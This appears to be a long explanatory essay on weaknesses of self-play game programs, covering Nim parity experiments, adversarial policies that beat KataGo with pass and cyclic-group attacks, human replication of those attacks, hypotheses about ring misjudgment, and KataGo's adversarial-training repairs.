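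The players came to prefer different openings and pawn structures. The best single player was 30 rating points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, and the team was 50 points stronger when a selection method chose among its members. These gains correspond to scores of about 54% and 57% against AlphaZero. The team also solved more positions than AlphaZero in five sets of difficult chess puzzles.

One of the puzzle scores counts a puzzle as solved if any member of the team finds the answer. This can overstate the team's strength in a real game, where it has to choose which member's move to play. Zahavy and colleagues' selection methods recovered part of this advantage. More elaborate ways of pairing opponents added little, perhaps because chess has few rock-paper-scissors cycles. The gain seems to have come more from variety in style than from the matchmaking a league uses.

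### When more positions may not help

Frequent visits to a position won't correct a mistake there if the network can't learn the rule that determines the right move. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, studied this problem with Nim, a game whose perfect strategy can be written in a few lines. Players take turns removing any number of counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

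To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. The goal is to leave an even number in every column. Any reply then makes at least one column odd, and the player can make them all even again. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
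| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes both even. Parity, whether a count is odd or even, is hard to learn from examples because changing any single digit reverses it. In Go, half the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding a single heap can make the rest uninformative.

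Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The policy picked winning moves much more often than chance with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven. On the seven-heap board, the program's rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

They also report that the value network's accuracy fell from 90% with five heaps to about 50% with seven, but these figures are hard to interpret and are weaker evidence than the policy results. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that predicted a win from every position would also score 90%.

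More search didn't always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap, but the policy gave a 97.4% probability to taking 8. The search gave the winning move about nine of more than 4 million visits. In a six-heap position where the policy gave its wrong move a lower probability, the search gave the winning move 99% of 4 million visits.

To separate the network's limits from those of self-play, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stores every position separately. On five heaps, the table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play therefore provided enough information to play much better than the network did. A table can represent any strategy, so its remaining errors must come from positions that self-play rarely visited or from poor training targets. Both kinds of error occurred even in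 this small game.

In a second test, Zhou and Riis gave each player separate heaps, so that the best strategy was to remove one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds. That rules out some bugs in the program, but the new strategy is so much simpler that the test provides little evidence about parity in particular. They also used small networks and no more than 100 visits per move in training, and they don't claim that AlphaZero could never master Nim.

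Riis (2024) later proved in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that one restricted type of network cannot play perfect Nim on boards of every size. This type has a fixed number of layers, and a fixed number of active inputs is enough to switch on any unit, however large the board. Such a network can combine many small patterns but can't compute the parity of an arbitrarily long input. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks, whose units can weigh all their inputs at once, and it doesn't rule out perfect play on a board of fixed size.

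Riis also found ways around the limit. One is to show the network the previous board along with the current one. If the previous board had only even columns, the network only has to find the heap that the opponent changed and cancel out the change, instead of adding up all the heaps. Another is to have the network read the heaps one at a time and keep a running parity for each column.

Riis tested the first idea on 20 heaps with a million training examples that included the correct moves. A network that saw only the current board still rarely chose the right move, while one that saw both boards learned to choose it. The training didn't use self-play, so self-play can't explain the first network's failure. Riis has not yet tested whether a program that saw both boards could learn the strategy through self-play.

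## How adversaries were trained to beat superhuman Go programs

A program trained by self-play learns many positions badly, but most of them never make it lose a game, because its opponents don't steer toward them. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to look for mistakes that an opponent can bring about. Their main victim was a 40-block KataGo network, the strongest one with a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments.

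### Training against a frozen victim

Like any player, the adversary can only place a stone or pass. It has what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position and use the outputs, but it can't read the weights, the learned numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has this much access. The victim's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from its losses.

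Training follows the AlphaZero loop, except that the adversary plays against the victim instead of a copy of itself. The adversary trains only on positions where it is to move, because training on the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim.

The adversary also needs a different search from the one used in self-play. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy. An adversary that did this would prepare for an opponent that plays like itself. Its search therefore samples a reply from the victim's policy network whenever the victim is to move in the search tree, and uses the usual PUCT formula on the adversary's own turns.

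As an invented example, suppose the adversary is losing badly but can set a trap that works unless the victim finds the one saving reply. An ordinary search models a capable opponent, so it explores the saving reply more as visits add up, and the trap's average value sinks toward −1. The adversary's search instead weights replies by the victim's policy. If that policy gives the saving reply a probability of only 5%, the search values the trap at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, and the adversary plays it.

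This prediction is accurate only for a victim that plays directly from its policy, without search. If searching raised the chance of the saving reply to 60%, the trap's true value would be −0.20, but the adversary's estimate would still be 0.90. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, this makes the adversary's search take about 4,096 times as much computation, so they mostly used the policy-only version.

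The adversary's network starts with random weights, which encourages exploration but means it loses almost every early game against a strong opponent. It can still learn from those losses because it also trains on KataGo's extra targets, such as who ends up owning each point. Wang and colleagues also gave it a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. It started against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved on to a later one when its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50%. In the longer of their two main runs, the adversary played eleven successive networks that used no search, then played the last of them again as its search increased from 2 to 131,072 visits per move.

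The adversary uses a small network with six blocks. Evaluating a position with it takes about 1/48 as much computation as with the victim's 40-block network. In most tests, the adversary used 600 search visits per move.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the 40-block network playing without search, at roughly the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train the victim.

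This adversary takes one corner and scatters loose stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the loose stones keep the empty points in KataGo's much larger area from counting, so the adversary wins with its corner.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone, its network estimated its probability of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a victory by 135 points on average. It then passed and lost by an average of 86 points.

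Much simpler opponents could exploit the same error in weaker networks. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves and answers a pass with a pass if that wins the game. It won every game against an older 20-block KataGo network playing without search.

A little search removes the problem, because the program then checks what happens if both sides pass. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games with its usual model of the victim and 88% with the exact one. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the exact model, and from 32 visits on, the attack stopped working.

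### The objection about scoring

In a LessWrong discussion titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, Go players objected that the attack exploits a technicality. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. One commenter argued that KataGo was doing what its human users want, since few people enjoy playing on while a program captures dead stones.

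One of the researchers behind the attack replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules as the adversary. Those rules remove some dead stones automatically, but not the adversary's. The researcher added that KataGo would not have won the games in question under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

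A critic in the same discussion doubted that this problem was worth fixing. The critic argued that such positions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn them, that hardly anyone runs KataGo without search, and that a program that handles the position correctly after a few search visits has no practical weakness there. This fairly describes the pass attack, which exposed a real error in the network but not one that matters in normal use.

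Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack by patching KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own completely safe territory. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, so the patch lowered its rating by about 30 points. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against patched victims, and it learned to win by a different method.

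Because the patch stopped KataGo from passing, it sometimes made the program lose its own stones in a seki, a standoff between two opposing groups in which whichever player moves first loses stones. The right choice in a seki is to leave the area alone, which late in the game can mean passing. Another adversary learned to win this way against the patched version, but it lost to the original. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the adversary behind their main result against both versions, to rule out that it was winning only because of the patch.

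### A cyclic game, move by move

In the new strategy, the adversary has some stones in the middle, KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones (a cyclic group), and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring is now in a capturing race, and KataGo often fails to defend it in time.

An expert Go player on the team annotated a typical game, in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White:

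- **Moves 1–9.** White plays odd, inferior moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is above 90%, and a strong human would also have a large advantage as Black.
- **Move 20.** White starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere, White stays close to the edges, which leaves the center to Black.
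- **Move 74.** White begins to use the "dead" stones as the core of an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it slowly surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which have looped around and joined up into a ring. Black is so strong in the area that it leaves several of White's moves unanswered.
- **Move 189.** Up to this point, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one. White now closes the trap, and the ring can't escape.
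- **The rest of the game.** Play continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no way to make up for the loss.

In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% most of the way through. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually.

These games are rarely close. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ten sample games at 4,096 visits, of which the adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives away most of the board to build the trap, so it has very little left if the trap fails.

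Early in training, the adversary beat weak networks by capturing groups in no consistent pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring stronger networks into building large groups with few liberties, amid many kos and single stones that KataGo could capture. These groups were usually not rings. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings, but it still struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps.

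A six-block network, one of the weakest in the curriculum, became harder to beat during this process. The annotators suspected that it was no better at judging the trap. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some happened to save the group.

### How much search helps

The table gives the final adversary's results against the 40-block network. The adversary had 600 visits per move in every match.

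| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did at least as well against the original version as against the patched one, so the patch can't explain its wins. More search clearly helped KataGo. The drop in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance, but with only 50 games per match, the drop from 82% to 72% could be. The last two matches ran the search on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads to finish in reasonable time. This usually makes a search somewhat weaker for the same number of visits, so the adversary's win rates in those matches may be a little too high. Even so, ten million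 visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which makes this much search impractical as a defense.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much search KataGo needs to avoid the decisive mistake. They took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But in five such positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

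This is partly because the adversary learned to make the capture unavoidable earlier. Search can detect the danger more easily when KataGo's mistake comes closer to the capture. In 25 games that the earlier adversary won against low-search victims, the last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

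The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, but in 5 of those it had held a winning position at some point. Its search had modelled KataGo as playing without search, and this simulated opponent failed to defend. Wang and colleagues replayed the mistaken decision from each of the five games with a more realistic model of KataGo. Giving the simulated KataGo 100 visits corrected three of the decisions, and 100,000 visits corrected all five. This kind of attack could therefore achieve higher win rates than those measured.

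### Ruling out a stronger player

Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train the victim. An earlier checkpoint, trained with 7.6% of the victim's compute, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but the later games took a lot of compute because the victim searched so much in them.

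Training an adversary with a small share of the victim's compute doesn't prove that it found an exploit. KataGo's entire 2019 run used less than a quarter of the attack's compute, so the same amount of compute as the attack could train a very good ordinary Go player. If a more efficient method produced a better player than KataGo, that player would win by playing better Go.

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against people. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White, according to *Human games*. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both of his games against it. The team also put the cyclic adversary on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice rank.

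The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted the human's moves with KataGo's network. It might have won more games with a better model of the human. But the adversary also does poorly against some KataGo networks it wasn't trained to beat, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the model made much difference. The adversary therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

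The results on different board sizes point to the same weakness. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19 but won only on boards 12×12 or larger, the sizes on which it builds rings.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues then played the same adversary, without retraining it, against two other programs. Its search still used KataGo to model the opponent. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000.

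These win rates are low, but a novice would normally win no games. In the LessWrong discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers behind the attack calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would be rated about 3,245, which is high enough for the top 250. The wins also came from capturing rings, so the other two programs share at least part of KataGo's weakness.

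Better evidence comes from Kellin Pelrine, a co-author ranked one level below the top amateur rank, according to a Financial Times article excerpted by the American Go Association. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independently run KataGo bot that was the strongest available there. Pelrine also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

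Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones. A top professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, needed a two-stone head start to win his 2026 match against a later version of KataGo.

Pelrine's games against KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move followed the same plan. In the KataGo game, Pelrine had the inner stones in place by move 36. At move 95, Pelrine gave KataGo a position where its best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. By move 122, Pelrine had surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigned at move 210. An attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine beat Leela Zero in 6 of 9 games at 4,096 visits, a much higher win rate than the adversary's, although at a lower search setting.

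Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. A person can learn it from game records without memorizing exact moves, and an attacker who learns it on an open program can use it against one whose network they can't access.

### An attack on an AlphaZero replica

*Approximate Exploitability* (2022), by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, presented a similar attack, developed independently. It starts from the fact that once one player's strategy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a learning problem for the other player alone, with the fixed player as part of the environment. The optimal solution is the best response to the fixed strategy.

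Poker researchers had used this idea before. They could compute exact best responses in one form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but larger games required shortcuts based on knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the shortcuts with a learned network and tree search. In games with hidden cards, their search calculates how likely each possible hand is from how the opponent has played. Go has no hidden information, so the search doesn't need this step and only has to use the opponent's policy for the opponent's moves. On smaller games, the method came close to the exact best response.

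Wang and colleagues report that the method won 90% of Go games against an AlphaZero replica playing without search and 65% against the replica with 800 visits. The calculation used for KataGo gives the replica an exploitability of at least 0.30 at 800 visits.

The two attacks differ mostly in what researchers could examine. The AlphaZero replica is proprietary, and nobody had tested it against human players or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of comparisons with other programs, and the estimates ranged from around the top 300 human players to slightly stronger than Lee Sedol. KataGo is clearly stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and because it is public, outsiders could check the attack on it and study how the attack works. We can't tell from the win rates against the replica whether that attack used rings or a different weakness, but they make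 it unlikely that KataGo's changes to AlphaZero's method caused its vulnerability.

### Are these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that if strong human players can consistently beat the best programs, then the programs aren't superhuman. A commenter on the post objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found using a considerable fraction of KataGo's training compute. The author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and that a player who beats the world champion with a computer's opening idea still gets the win.

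The reader replied that if you could query a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and train a program to find a line that beats him, it would be doubtful whether you were the one beating him. This objection has some force, because nobody gets that kind of access to a human opponent. KataGo had also been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did. But the objection doesn't account for the results of Pelrine, who had no computer help during the games and needed only a strategy that can be described in a paragraph.

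I think the disagreement is mostly about two different claims. One is that KataGo beats the best humans when they play Go as they normally would. This is all a rating measures, and nothing in the attack contradicts it. The other is that no human can beat KataGo, which was false for the networks of 2022 and early 2023. Retraining has since made the original attack much less effective, but later attacks beat the retrained networks too.

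A human champion who lost a huge ring of stones to an amateur would review the game and be careful the next time, but a frozen network will keep making the same mistake until its developers retrain it.

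## Why the programs misjudge cyclic groups

In most of the games that KataGo loses to the cyclic adversary, it gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured this misplaced confidence with a penalty for each forecast:

penalty = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that KataGo gave the eventual winner. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was only 1%. In games that the adversary won against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, the average penalty stayed well above its level in ordinary self-play for most of the game. It came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. In one game, KataGo's forecast swung back and forth during a ko fight before settling on a loss.

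Some of this penalty comes from KataGo's later play. In the annotated game from the previous section, Black could still save its ring until move 189, so a forecast of a Black win at move 150 was right for any player who would defend in time. After move 189 no defence existed, and a high estimate of Black's chances was wrong. KataGo therefore fails to defend while it can, and then overestimates its chances once it is too late.

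### Positions one stone apart

To check that the ring itself causes the misjudgment, Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and opened the ring by swapping the colour of one stone. The swap changed the score by at most one point. Every group kept its liberties and its status as alive or dead, and the best next moves stayed the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. They got the same result with a position they built by hand.

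Wu found the same in his own tests, which he described in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In many positions the error disappeared when he opened the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the network. An activation is a number that one unit of the network produces for a given position. In the 40-block network, each main layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid of activations, one per board point. The activations for a closed ring and an opened ring were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board.

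The same channels also differed, but less, when the ring was alive in both positions. They showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken and the changed stone made no difference. Wang and colleagues also compared the network with a later checkpoint that had trained on ring positions. The same channels stood out, and the training had changed them in much the same way as opening the ring did.

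This links the channels to rings, but it doesn't show that the channels cause the mistake. The checkpoints with and without the extra training already diverge clearly around layers 21 and 22, and Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. KataGo's pooling layers also send information about the whole board to every point, so a channel that changes everywhere at once could just carry the network's estimate of who is ahead, which differs between the two positions anyway.

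A stronger test would copy the channels' values from the opened ring into the network while it evaluates the closed one. If the evaluation then became correct, the channels would be part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels, but their comparison covers only four pairs of positions and shows only where the activations differ.

### Counting liberties around a ring

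A convolutional network passes information between neighboring points, so what it learns about a long group has to travel from stone to stone. Wu suspects that the network learned to count liberties this way, adding each stone's liberties to a count passed along the group. This would give the right count for a group that branches like a tree, because each liberty reaches each stone by only one route, but in a group that forms a ring, the same liberties could go around and be counted repeatedly.

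The following example is an illustration, since nobody has found this exact procedure inside KataGo. Stones 1 to 20 form a chain, and each passes a message to the next:

message from stone i = liberties of stone i + message from stone i − 1

The same rule applies in the other direction. A stone's total is its own liberties plus the messages from both sides. Suppose the group has four liberties, one next to each of stones 5, 10, 15 and 20. The table shows the total at stone 1, first when the chain is open and then when stone 20 also touches stone 1.

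| Steps | Open chain | Closed ring |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

If the stones surrounding the ring have seven liberties, the ring loses the capturing race because it has only four. A count of 16 makes it appear to win easily. Stopping after 10 steps would give the right count for this ring but only half the liberties of the open chain. A procedure that works for both must track which liberties it has already counted.

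Keeping track takes more of the network's capacity, and training rarely rewards it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional Go, he notes, such a case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognize them.

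Another comment in the discussion compares this to a familiar programming mistake. A program that counts liberties by moving from stone to stone is shorter if it doesn't record which stones it has visited. It works on every group that doesn't contain a loop, so a programmer who tests it only on ordinary groups won't notice the error.

The post's author doubted that this could be the whole story, because KataGo can solve simpler problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this success supports the hypothesis, since KataGo fails specifically when a large ring is present. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right, even if some details are wrong.

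But miscounting alone can't explain every loss. KataGo's inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the correct count for a ring that is close to capture. In 6 of the 25 games against low-search victims that Wang and colleagues examined, the last chance to save the ring came three moves before the capture. The adversary made two of those three moves, so the ring would normally have had about two liberties left. KataGo had that count as an input and still chose a losing move.

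Go programs also misjudge large groups that are not rings. Wang and colleagues mention known cases in which programs overlooked that a very large group could be captured on the next move, and their adversary beat KataGo with large groups of other shapes before it settled on rings. These cases better fit a broader hypothesis, that the network has learned a local procedure for judging whether a group lives. Liberty counts would be one part of that procedure, and it would fail worst on closed rings.

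### Why search doesn't correct the mistake

KataGo's search averages many network evaluations. Suppose that each evaluation is the true value plus an error *b* that all of them share, plus independent noise with variance σ². The average of n evaluations then has this expected squared error:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

As an invented example, suppose the ring is doomed, so the true value is −1, but the network's evaluations average 0.98, which corresponds to a 99% chance of winning. The shared error is 1.98. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a single evaluation has an expected squared error of 3.92 + 0.09 = 4.01. Averaging over 1,000 visits removes almost all the noise, but the expected squared error is still about 3.92 because every evaluation includes the same shared error.

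The search can correct the network's error about the ring if it reaches the capture, because the network then evaluates a position without the ring. But the search uses KataGo's own network for both sides. If that network rates the ring as safe, filling the ring's liberties looks like a waste of moves, so the search seldom explores those moves for the attacker.

When all moves look equally good, the PUCT formula spreads visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Suppose that on each of the attacker's turns, the policy gives a total of 2% to moves that fill a liberty of the ring, and that KataGo's side keeps playing elsewhere. A capture that needs two such moves then takes about 2,500 visits to find, one that needs three takes 125,000, and one that needs four takes more than 6 million. The traps that beat KataGo at ten million visits were 8.4 moves deep on average, and the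 adversary made about half of those moves.

Even when the search finds the capture, that result is at first one evaluation among many wrong ones. The search has to revisit the line often enough to noticeably lower the average evaluation of KataGo's preferred move. It then has to explore the saving move, which the policy rarely suggests because defending a group that seems safe looks like a wasted turn.

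Wang and colleagues tested how much search it takes to correct the decisive mistake in two sets of positions from lost games: the ten mentioned in the previous section, and the six in which the capture came only three moves later. The table counts only moves that clearly win, since some other moves just postponed the decision.

| Visits | Winning move found, first set (of 10) | Winning move found, three-move traps (of 6) |
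|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo had not solved the last of the three-move traps at 1 million visits, but it found the right move at 2.5 million. Three moves is very shallow for a search this large, so the difficulty must come mostly from the low probability the network assigns to the right moves, and a deeper trap multiplies that difficulty.

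### A Go program built on a transformer

Wu ran test positions through Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another open-source version of AlphaZero), and all three misjudged cyclic groups as badly as KataGo did. All four programs learned through self-play and use convolutional networks, so either could be the cause.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a recipe similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The program learned only from self-play games and trained for 563 GPU-days.

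Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program plays at the level of the top humans at 32,768 visits per move. According to the project page *Vision transformer*, it also won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits, beating Yilun Yang and splitting two games with Ryan Li. It lost the first game to Li after falling behind in the flying dagger, a complicated corner sequence that had already exposed blind spots in earlier programs. It won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid that sequence.

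The transformer also misjudges rings. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat the transformer by hand with the same kind of attack. The transformer misjudges rings even on 11×11 boards, where information doesn't have far to travel.

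The failure therefore doesn't require convolutions. *Vision transformer* goes further and rules them out as the root cause, while Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid the problem. Convolutions could still make it worse, and convolutional networks and transformers could fail for different reasons.

The result is also consistent with a version of Wu's hypothesis. A transformer can attend directly to a distant stone, but it still has to compute whether that stone belongs to the same group, which depends on all the stones in between. It could learn to follow these connections one at a time and make a similar mistake on a ring. Before the experiment, Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

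Unlike the original, the fine-tuned adversary leaves little open space on the board and tends to build small groups inside the ring. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, a commenter suggested that the original attack might have been partly specific to convolutional networks. Wu answered that which variant an adversary uses means little. Rings differ in size, in the kind of eye they have, in whether the group inside is alive, and in many other ways. Once an adversary finds one variant that works, it gains little by finding others.

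### Self-play, depth or deep learning in general

With convolutions ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on cyclic ones.

An experiment without self-play complicates this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its convolutional ones. They then tested both on 24 games in which the adversary had built a ring against KataGo.

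The networks had to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The convolutional network's average squared error was 2.58, and the mixed network's was 1.07. Answering 0 everywhere would give an error of about 1, so the mixed network did no better than that, and the convolutional network's predictions were confidently wrong. Each network also played 720 games against the adversary from openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

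Self-play is therefore not necessary for the failure either, since the convolutional network was trained on human games and still misjudged the rings. These networks are much weaker than KataGo, so some of the losses may reflect general weakness, but the ownership errors suggest that the rings themselves also caused losses. Large rings are rare in human games, as they are in self-play.

The mixed network's better results don't show that adding transformer blocks solves the problem. Ju and colleagues used the original adversary, which had trained against KataGo, without retraining it against the new network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost few games to that adversary until they fine-tuned the adversary.

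A deeper network would have more steps in which to trace a ring, but depth hasn't prevented the failure in convolutional networks. Before KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training, the adversary won all 50 games against a 60-block network with 200 visits per move. Nobody has published a similar comparison for transformers of different depths.

Wu's first results with the added positions also suggest that depth isn't the main limit. A few tenths of a percent of self-play games began with a ring on the board, and within two months KataGo's predictions had improved greatly in many such positions. Evidently the networks could represent more accurate evaluations than they had learned, at least for some kinds of ring.

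That leaves deep learning in general, which is too broad to explain much by itself. A more specific version is that a neural network tends to learn the simplest procedure that works on nearly all its training data. If exceptions are rare enough, training does little to push the network towards a more complicated procedure that handles them. This predicts that any network trained on games with few rings will misjudge rings, wherever the games come from. The results for all the networks tested so far fit this prediction, but none of those networks had seen many rings from the start of training.

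After the transformer experiment, Wu took a similar view. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, he attributes the failure to the rarity of rings in self-play and to weak generalization from ordinary capturing races. I think this is the best-supported explanation, because it accounts for the failures of both kinds of network and for the improvement after Wu added ring positions. It leaves open what the networks compute instead of the right answer.

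Explaining why the programs misjudge cyclic groups would require examining a network's internal workings, and no published study appears to have done so for this failure. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examined how Leela Zero reads ladders and gives liberty counting as an example of a general concept that a Go network should have. One of the researchers involved expected that a rough explanation of the cyclic attack would not be hard to find, but added that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress. Ju and colleagues published maps of which points their mixed network draws on, including one that highlights the white stones that survive to the end of the game. These maps show where the network gets its information, but not how it combines that information into a judgment.

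One could test Wu's hypothesis directly by looking for channels whose activations rise with a group's liberties. If he is right, those activations should be too high when the group closes into a ring and return to normal when one stone opens the ring.

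## What happened when the weakness was repaired

If KataGo misjudges cyclic groups because it rarely sees them, training it on more of them should help. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022. Researchers have since attacked the repaired networks several times. The repairs stopped the attacks the developers knew about, but new attacks succeeded each time.

### Ring positions in KataGo's training

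KataGo's repair is a form of adversarial training, or further training on games or positions from known attacks. According to Tseng and colleagues, the public training run initially used hand-written ring positions, based on the original adversary's strategy, to start 0.08% of its self-play games. Online Go players then found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo starts about 14% of its games from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, such as the flying dagger, so the ring positions are a small part of an existing method.

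In *Ars Technica article about go*, forum user luigi quotes Wu as saying that the adversary made it much easier to generate examples of rings to train on. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page by the researchers behind the attack, these training games start with the attack already under way, so the capture is close enough for KataGo's search to find. The result of the game can then correct the value network.

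Progress was uneven at first. A post apparently by Wu in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* presents test positions with rings that should live. KataGo should have given the ring's owner at least a 90% chance of winning, but its estimates varied widely. Many had dropped sharply partway through the training because the network had overcorrected and treated safe rings as dead. A later post by the same author compares KataGo to an amateur who practises one type of problem, doesn't meet it again for several hundred games, and then fails to recognize a slightly different form of it.

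By May 2023, the repair had worked against the original adversary. A 60-block KataGo network from that month beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without any search. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against this network, and it won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits per move. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 (17.5%), though with so few games the true rate could be between about 7% and 33%. The new attack still used a ring, but in the middle of one side instead of in the corner.

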